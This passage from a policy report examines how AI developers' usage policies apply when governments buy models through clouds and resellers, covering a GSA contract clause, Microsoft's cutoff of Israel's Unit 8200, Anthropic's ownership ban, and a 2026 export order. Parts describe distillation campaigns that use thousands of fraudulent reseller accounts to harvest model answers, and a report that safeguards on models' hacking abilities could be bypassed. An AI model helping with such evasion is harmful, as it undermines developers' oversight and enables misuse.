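Suppose a civilian agency orders Claude Opus 4.8 through a distributor's schedule contract and runs it on Bedrock in GovCloud. One of its analysts asks the model for a list of people likely to attend a protest. The agency's lawyers consider the request lawful, but Anthropic's usage policy forbids it.

Under the March draft, the agency's licence would have covered any lawful purpose, and neither Anthropic's policy nor Amazon's could have justified a refusal. Claude might still have refused because of its training, and the agency couldn't have demanded a retrained model.

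The distributor, however, would have promised the government a use that Anthropic had never licensed, and a seller can't normally grant rights it doesn't hold. Anthropic might have pursued the distributor or Amazon for breach of its terms, while the government held the distributor responsible for Anthropic's behavior. A cautious distributor would have stopped offering Claude until Anthropic changed its policy. The draft would therefore have pressured developers mainly through their resellers, without the government having to argue with any developer directly.

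Under the June draft, whether Anthropic's ban applies depends on what the agency ordered. If the agency bought Claude to summarize letters from the public, the protest list falls outside the licence and the ban stands. If the order describes the work as assessing threats at public events, the agency could argue that the ban conflicts with what it paid for, and that the government's terms prevail. Anthropic could reply that the licence covers only uses it offers commercially, and that it offers this one to no one. It is hard to predict which argument a contract judge would prefer.

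The October version probably gives the same result, so Anthropic's policy would still apply under an ordinary order. An agency that wants an exemption has to write it into the order, which gives the distributor, and Anthropic through it, a chance to object before signing. This is better for Anthropic than the March draft, which exempted the agency by default. But it helps only if the order is specific, since a phrase like "analytical support" could cover analyzing both letters from the public and lists of protesters.

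If the agency buys GPT on Bedrock, the analysis is the same, with OpenAI's usage policy in place of Anthropic's. If it buys GPT on Azure, Microsoft's terms apply, and OpenAI's policy may never have bound the agency. In that case, the clause could override only Microsoft's rules.

The route also determines whether the developer has any duties under the clause. In the October version, a subcontractor is a company that supplies something for the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data", in Wiley's summary. If an agency buys ChatGPT through a distributor and OpenAI runs the service, OpenAI handles the prompts and must comply. On Bedrock, Amazon handles the prompts, and the developer can't see them. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore supply the model without being subject to the flow-down terms.

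This spares developers much of the paperwork, but weakened guardrails may go unreported. The distributor must report them within seven days of a change, yet the developer is the company most likely to know about them, and on Bedrock the clause may not require it to tell anyone. The distributor would have to rely on Amazon's contract with the developer or on what the developer publishes about each new model.

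### Limits on who may see the prompts

All three versions of the clause make it harder to notice when an agency breaks a usage policy that still applies. The March draft required "eyes off" handling of government data. People at the contractor or service provider could read prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident, and they had to log each instance and give the government access to the log. In June, GSA replaced this with a list of technical controls to keep staff from viewing the data at all, according to Letson and colleagues.

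Anthropic requires Amazon to store prompts to the Fable models and be able to review them, including in GovCloud. The June controls would have directly conflicted with this requirement, and the government's terms would have prevailed. Anthropic would then have had to waive the requirement for agencies or stop selling them its strongest general models.

The October clause is more flexible. It lets companies that provide hosting, security, maintenance and similar services access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Amazon could argue that checking for stolen credentials is a security task. It would have a harder time arguing that it needs to read an agency's prompts to check whether the agency is breaking Anthropic's rule on surveillance, because it can perform the contract without doing so.

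Developers might not get even the anonymized statistics about government customers that Amazon can share about commercial ones. GSA added a definition of "Government Usage Context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records can qualify together even if none would alone. A monthly count of an agency's prompts that a classifier had flagged as surveillance might well qualify.

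Most of the reporting duties are owed to the government. The prime contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours if it learns of a material violation of the clause, including one by a subcontractor. The March draft did not require anyone to tell a developer that an agency had broken the developer's usage policy, and none of the changes that Wiley or Will describe would add that requirement.

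There are good reasons for much of this. Prompts from a tax office or a health agency contain confidential information about other people, and a list of questions can reveal an investigation before anyone is charged. The government also fairly objects that suppliers can rewrite ordinary commercial terms at short notice, as Anthropic can on Bedrock. But the same confidentiality also protects forbidden projects, and GSA left it to the agency to distinguish them from legitimate work.

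### What industry and scholars objected to

Companies complained first about the process. GSA released the March draft in a routine update to the schedules instead of through formal rulemaking, which left very little time for comment, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin observed in *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA extended the deadline from 20 March to 3 April and removed the clause from that update. It allowed almost seven weeks for comment on the second draft and held a public listening session on it in July.

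GSA's clearest substantive concession was on the licence. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower June wording but still wanted GSA to clarify the clause's scope, narrow the terms on who owns data and intellectual property, phase in the requirements and reduce the cost of complying. It also considered the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

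BSA, a software trade association, said that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to model developers. A flow-down clause depends on the prime contractor having the power to refuse to hire a subcontractor that won't sign. A distributor selling Claude has no such power over Anthropic, which can sell through someone else. Jenner & Block added that some AI suppliers have no contract with the government and may not even know that they are supporting a federal project. This is especially true of open-weight models, since a contractor can download one without speaking to its developer.

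Nvidia suggested the solution that GSA largely adopted. Its head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote in a comment quoted by Will that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The October clause accordingly dropped the four roles. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and must document what it did. A distributor can meet that standard without controlling Anthropic.

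GSA made only a limited exception for open models. Contractors don't have to pass down the rules on foreign control for models whose developers publish the weights, code and training data. The exception doesn't cover models with only published weights, which include most well-known open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had raised major concerns about the June draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the draft.

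The other long argument was about political bias. A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to keep a model neutral and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The June draft removed the example but made the duty stricter by requiring contractors to ensure neutrality. It also extended the duty to system prompts, the standing instructions that an integrator often writes. A reseller could have lost a contract because of a system prompt it wrote, even if the developer's model was unchanged.

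The October version calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective and to have it acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the retreat (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), which she thought showed how unworkable the earlier requirement had been, both technically and contractually. GSA also adopted something close to the test she had proposed in July for deciding which usage records need protection. She still saw a tension between protecting sensitive information and avoiding terms that deter suppliers or make their products worse.

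Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement but warned that an official could still read "objectivity" broadly enough to "force the hand of a vendor". The government also kept the right to run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported testing for bias but didn't know what that phrase meant. She feared that officials could use it to reject a company over content they disliked.

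The new suspension power strengthens her concern. Under the earlier drafts, an official who disliked a model's answers could suspend the model only after a performance problem. Now the official can suspend it without waiting for one, and the distributor has to persuade the agency to turn it back on.

The clause doesn't seem to have deterred developers so far. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA expanded its government-wide deal with Anthropic on 27 October, eight days after the clause took effect. Agencies get 40% off metered use of Claude models with no minimum purchase. The discount doesn't show which usage limits Anthropic kept, but GSA was helping other agencies buy Claude eight months after removing it from its own platform.

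## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a cloud company cuts off a military customer

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Journalists had reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Israeli military also bought OpenAI's models through Azure, but Microsoft acted under its own terms of service, and there is no sign that OpenAI took part in the decision.

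### GPT-4 for the Israeli military

The Israeli army began buying GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023, five months before OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. The January 2025 investigation, conducted with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, drew on leaked defense ministry records and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. These documents make the evidence of military access during the ban firmer for Israel than for the Pentagon, but they don't show what the army did with the model.

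In the first year of the Gaza war, GPT-4 made up about a quarter of the ministry's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services, and translation made up about half. Roughly a third of the ministry's purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, but +972 Magazine couldn't tell whether GPT-4 ran on any of them.

Using internal company data, the Associated Press reported in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times what it had been before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. According to the records that +972 saw, the military's use of AI services had risen 64-fold by the same month. The two investigations probably used different measures or starting points, and any multiple looks large when early use is small. The Associated Press also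 found that the military's data on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then search the text, for instance to find people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the army's own targeting systems. The army said its analysts, together with senior officers, independently examined each target. But another officer had seen targeting mistakes that began with a bad machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew.

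OpenAI responded that it had no partnership with Israel's military, and it had said much the same about the Pentagon. In both cases, the customer's contract was with Microsoft.

### A first review finds nothing

In May 2025, after protests by its employees, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and additional fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reported that the company also acknowledged selling the Israeli military advanced AI and cloud services during the war.

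Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. It didn't mention that it also avoids reading what customers store on Azure, which turned out to be the more important limit.

### Millions of calls on Dutch servers

On 6 August 2025, the same three outlets published a second investigation, based on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and more leaked documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate, specially protected area within Azure. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people.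 Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used its archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

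Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The army claimed that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the ministry with Azure cloud and AI services.

On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. Smith named neither the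 unit nor the AI services, so it isn't clear whether the unit lost access to OpenAI's models.

### Why journalists found it first

Microsoft and Covington worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files in either the August or September stage of the investigation. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

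Microsoft's abuse monitoring for AI models wouldn't have filled this gap, since it checks prompts and answers rather than stored audio files. Even if it had covered the unit's AI requests, a reviewer might have seen only ordinary Arabic conversations submitted for translation.

But the privacy promise explains only part of the failure. The second review relied on Microsoft's own business records, many of which must have existed during the first. The Associated Press had also used internal Microsoft data to link several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). When an electronic intelligence unit rents large amounts of storage and its army buys transcription and translation, a supplier can ask what the storage is for without opening a file. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio, and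 that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

Microsoft's headquarters may not have heard this from its Israeli staff, some of whom had served in the unit. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Employees with Israeli security clearances may also not have been free to describe secret projects to managers in the United States. Microsoft hasn't said that this happened, but it later decided to review how it handles clearances abroad.

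The journalists avoided these obstacles by talking to people inside the unit and obtaining leaked documents, but a cloud company can't rely on similar reporting about its next military customer.

### Where the data went

Unit 8200 moved the surveillance data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. If so, the data was gone weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Microsoft had also given Unit 8200 time to leave by announcing a review.

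Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon. Amazon hasn't confirmed receiving it and said it has no "visibility into" customers' workloads. Microsoft's later account cites only press reports of a planned transfer to a competitor. The evidence for a wider move away from Microsoft is somewhat better. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* cited estimates that Israeli defense units had recently moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Microsoft was left mainly with simpler products, such as desktop software.

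### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google already had a contract that Israel had designed to prevent this kind of cut-off. In 2021 they signed the $1.2 billion agreement, called Project Nimbus, to host data for Israeli ministries, security services and military units for an initial seven years. The Guardian obtained leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The Wire, an Indian news site, republished +972's account of the documents.

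Under the reported terms, neither company may restrict how Israel uses its cloud, even if Israel breaks the company's terms of service. A company that restricted Israel's use would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This resembles the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, but adds a promise to keep the service running.

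Israeli officials also worried that a foreign court might order a company to hand over Israel's data and forbid it to tell Israel. The contract reportedly requires the company to signal such an order by sending Israel a payment based on the telephone code of the country that issued it. For an order from the United States, whose code is +1, the payment would be 1,000 shekels. Israel was thus trying to protect itself against both dangers that Farrell and Newman described, a foreign state reading its data at the hub and a foreign state cutting Israel off.

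Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, but neither answered when journalists asked whether it had ever used the code. Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, but it wouldn't say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. It also said both companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". This suggests that the terms aren't ordinary commercial ones, though it doesn't confirm the ban on suspension.

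Amazon or Google could still disable an account and pay the penalty, but the clause makes it expensive to give in to the kind of pressure Microsoft faced from employees, investors and the press. Microsoft also bid for Nimbus and lost, reportedly in part because the winners were willing to accept these conditions. Its separate contracts with the ministry left it free to enforce its own rules.

The contract's consequences for AI developers are uncertain. Israel wrote it before Amazon sold other companies' models on Bedrock, and the reported extracts don't mention such models. If "any service" includes Bedrock, Amazon might owe Israel a penalty for suspending the access of a military unit that had broken Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic could still ask for the suspension, but the risk of a penalty would give Amazon a strong reason to refuse.

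The digital-rights group EFF urged Amazon and Google in late 2024 to address the risks of Nimbus. More than a year and a half later, it reported that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply but had taken no meaningful action.

### What Microsoft changed

In autumn 2025, Microsoft created a way for employees to report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish. It announced further changes in June 2026 in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It is tightening its checks on national security work before signing contracts and plans to review projects again when their scope or the political situation changes. Employees will get clearer guidance on what customers may do and when to raise a concern.

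These changes address Microsoft's failure to ask questions more than its inability to see what customers are doing, since none of them involves looking at customers' files. A better review before signing could catch a customer that openly describes a surveillance project, and an anonymous channel could help an engineer who is uneasy about one. Neither will reveal much if the customer describes the project as secure storage and the engineers approve of it.

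Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli branch, left in May 2026 after an investigation into the branch's work with the defense ministry, and that several governance managers had also left. Headquarters was reportedly concerned that the branch hadn't been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and that other units were also breaking the rules. Globes also reported that Microsoft France would run the branch for now, but company sources denied this in Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. Microsoft declined to comment on either report.

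Microsoft's final account doesn't mention the departures, as The Decoder pointed out. It also adds little to the findings Smith announced nine months earlier. Outsiders still don't know how much of the Dutch storage held phone calls, which AI services the unit used or whether the investigators found other breaches.

### Too little, or none of Microsoft's business

Smith defended the cut-off by saying that Microsoft, like any company, decides what it sells, and that it doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. IHRB relied on the United Nations' principles for business and human rights, which say that a company should consider ending its relationship with a customer if it can't prevent that customer from causing serious harm. IHRB contrasted Microsoft with Palantir, which has openly defended its work for Israel's military.

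Human rights groups objected that Microsoft hadn't done enough. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but wanted Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked the company to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli authorities. According to the January 2025 leak, Azure also supported the system that the army uses to manage the population registry and movement of Palestinians, and served the air force unit that maintains databases of potential bombing targets. Microsoft hasn't announced an end to either service. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reported that shareholders rejected a proposal in December 2025 to make the company assess its human rights checks. Protest organizers were still demanding a complete break with the Israeli military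 in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

This objection is strong because Microsoft's rule applies to every customer, while its public findings concern only the allegations journalists had already made. Microsoft could answer that it shouldn't cut off a service without evidence of a breach, but its privacy promise makes that evidence hard to get.

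Israeli critics thought that Microsoft had gone too far. Bet Levi (2025), in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, wrote that the move raised questions about the army's dependence on American technology companies and its ability to operate in Gaza. Ynet blamed an organized and well-funded pressure campaign. These complaints rest on the argument, which the Pentagon also used against Anthropic, that a supplier shouldn't judge how an elected government defends its citizens. If the archive did help stop attacks, a sudden loss of access could have led to deaths, although the unit had apparently moved its data already.

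The democratic part of that argument is weaker here than it was for the Pentagon. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote for the Israeli government, so elections give them little protection from its surveillance. Microsoft was also enforcing terms that the ministry had accepted, which is narrower than judging a military campaign.

The critics' stronger objection is about proof, because Microsoft cut off a military customer during a war without looking at the files in question. Microsoft invited the ministry to show that its use complied with the terms, but an intelligence agency can hardly do that without disclosing secrets. Neither side has published the ministry's answer.

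The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. The ministry can also use Amazon and Google, which reportedly accepted limits on their right to suspend service under Nimbus, so it has little reason to give Microsoft sensitive work again unless Microsoft does the same.

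## Access from abroad: ownership limits, resale and export controls

Microsoft cut off part of Israel's defense ministry because of what it was doing on Azure. Developers also refuse customers because of their location or ownership, and in June 2026 the US government used export law to impose a similar restriction. Such exclusions work only if someone knows who the customer is. In a cloud sale, the cloud provider usually knows this, but it didn't write the developer's rule and may have its own reasons to keep the customer.

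### OpenAI's block and Azure's Chinese customers

In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers in China that from 9 July it would block API requests from anywhere outside its list of supported countries. Lu noted in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that the list left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The block applied to requests sent to OpenAI's own service, so it didn't affect customers who used OpenAI's models through Azure.

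Microsoft kept selling AI models to customers in China, including Hong Kong, after OpenAI blocked access from there. Its Hong Kong office said that "as an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions" and that eligible customers could still use models running outside the territory, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. A spokesperson said nothing had changed in mainland China either, according to OODAloop's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*.

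The day after OpenAI announced the block, Microsoft China used its WeChat account to encourage developers to move to Azure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure*. OpenAI was entitled to 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models, so it would still have earned money from customers it refused to serve directly.

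In October 2024, Microsoft stopped offering OpenAI's models on Azure to individuals in mainland China but kept them available to businesses, Feng reported in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*. Microsoft cited local regulations, not OpenAI's policy. As with the Pentagon a year earlier, OpenAI's policy didn't bind Azure customers because their contract was with Microsoft.

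### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company can avoid a purely regional rule by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic tried to close this gap by barring organizations controlled from a country it doesn't serve, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

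Anthropic reasoned that China can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to help build competing models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the rule as the first of its kind from a major US AI company and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

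US export law uses a different test, based on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. In May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

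A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Beijing company would normally fail both tests. The result is less clear if the company's Chinese founders own it personally and have moved its head office to Singapore. It would probably pass the export test because it has no parent company in China. It would also pass Anthropic's 50% test, which counts shares held by companies, but it might still break the broader ban on foreign control, depending on who actually runs it.

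Anthropic's announcement doesn't say who should trace a customer's owners when the customer buys through a cloud. On Bedrock, Anthropic may ask customers who they are, but they open their accounts with Amazon. A Singapore address and bank account would look normal and wouldn't reveal an owner in Beijing. Anthropic has more reason than Amazon to trace the owners, but it may have no reason to suspect such a customer.

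### Unauthorized resellers and copied answers

Companies that can't buy a model directly can buy access from an unauthorized reseller, which obtains accounts under false pretences. Some Chinese AI developers have used such resellers for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

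OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that accounts linked to employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI also described networks of "unauthorized resellers". Anthropic published its own findings the same month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It has since accused Alibaba of copying on a much larger scale, first in a June letter to two US senators and then in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) gives the letter's figures.

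| Published | Company accused | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | About 24,000 for the three companies together | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not given | Included above | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Included above | More than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million |
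| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | More than 3,500 at the daily peak | More than 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. The first averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second about 1.6 million. Alibaba may have increased its use, or Anthropic may have traced more accounts to it after writing the letter.

Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations, because it competes with these companies and campaigns for stricter export controls, and outsiders can't check how it identified them. But it said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms, and OpenAI's memo describes similar behavior. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which looks more like deliberate copying than ordinary use.

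The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the models trained on them improved. Anthropic said that in its own experiments it found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also concluded that the apparently rapid progress of the three companies it named in February depended "in significant part" on American models. The Chinese developers' own research may also have contributed, and Anthropic hasn't quantified either contribution.

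According to Anthropic, resellers spread their traffic across its own service and other companies' cloud marketplaces, so banning one account doesn't stop them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The totals in the table may leave out much of the copying done through those marketplaces, because Anthropic can't read the prompts of Amazon Bedrock customers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold some of the missing evidence about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and a cloud provider can check both without reading prompts. Anthropic now shares technical warning signs with cloud providers. This helps only if the providers act on the signs, and they earn revenue from each fraudulent account until someone closes it.

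Tighter controls by developers alone haven't been enough. According to ASIS International, a spring 2026 House Foreign Affairs Committee report found that Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and overseas intermediaries. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June that export controls didn't cover this kind of copying either.

### US rules on renting computing power abroad

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, much as banks do, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal covered companies that rent out computing power on which customers run software of their choice. A customer that only sends prompts to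 a ready-made model on a marketplace would probably have fallen outside it.

There is no sign that Commerce has put this rule into force. The reporting requirement also lost much of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. They would have had less reason to propose this if providers already had to report.

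The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving Commerce clear authority to regulate remote access to export-controlled technology. It was still pending in Congress on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The bill responds to a gap in the export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that Commerce decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that couldn't legally import an advanced chip could therefore rent remote access to the same chip in Malaysia.

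Commerce narrowed the gap without waiting for Congress, through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule restricts the supply of chips rather than remote access to them. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022.

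The rule counts linked data centres together, so cloud providers can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

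The rule also requires data centres to check their customers' "direct or indirect ownership or control", according to the text quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Anthropic's ownership rule requires the same kind of check but doesn't assign it to a cloud provider. But the two rules cover different customers. Commerce is mainly concerned with companies that use many chips, for example to train a model. A small Chinese-owned company that sends Claude a few thousand prompts would break Anthropic's rule but fall far below Commerce's threshold. Commerce's rule could still affect Microsoft's service for Chinese businesses if Microsoft runs it on enough chips outside the United States.

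Commerce also used the November rule to abolish most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licences that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The export category that the plan created for model weights no longer exists. Commerce has a detailed published rule for rented chips, but it has tried to control access to a finished model only once, in a letter to a single company.

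### The order of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent that letter to Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable or Mythos models. The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

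According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Users might then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

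Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Amazon cut off all Bedrock users at Anthropic's request. Customers of Google and Microsoft presumably lost the models too, but it isn't clear what those two companies did themselves.

The cloud providers couldn't easily have kept the models running for Americans alone. They sell mostly to organizations, and an American bank may have Canadian or Indian engineers. Amazon doesn't know the nationality of the person who typed a prompt, and if the bank has built Claude into an app for the public, the bank may not know either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

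Amazon could also have questioned whether the order applied to it, since the letter was addressed to Anthropic. But it would have taken a large legal risk by continuing to sell models that it knew the government had restricted and that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw. A single letter to Anthropic was therefore enough to remove the models from Bedrock, and the government did not have to act through Amazon.

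### Was the order legal?

Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found several problems with this reasoning. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and the letter didn't identify one. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on a remote server isn't an export if they receive no code or technical information. The military intelligence regulation is tied to particular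 countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

The government could reply that a model's answers can be dangerous information. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign intelligence officer, the officer would receive code that export law might restrict if an American emailed it. This argument could justify controls on some answers, but it is a weak reason to stop a Canadian from using the model to draft contracts. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

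Members of Congress also asked questions about the order in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, which called it "a significant new application of export control authorities". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order beforehand and weren't required to.

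Commerce eased the order on 26 June. A second letter let American organizations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 if they were on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. This was much easier to apply than the original order, because a cloud provider can check a customer's name against a list without knowing every employee's nationality.

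Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called it the end of an 18-day standoff. The withdrawal left a court with much less reason to rule on whether the order had been legal, so Commerce could try the same argument again.

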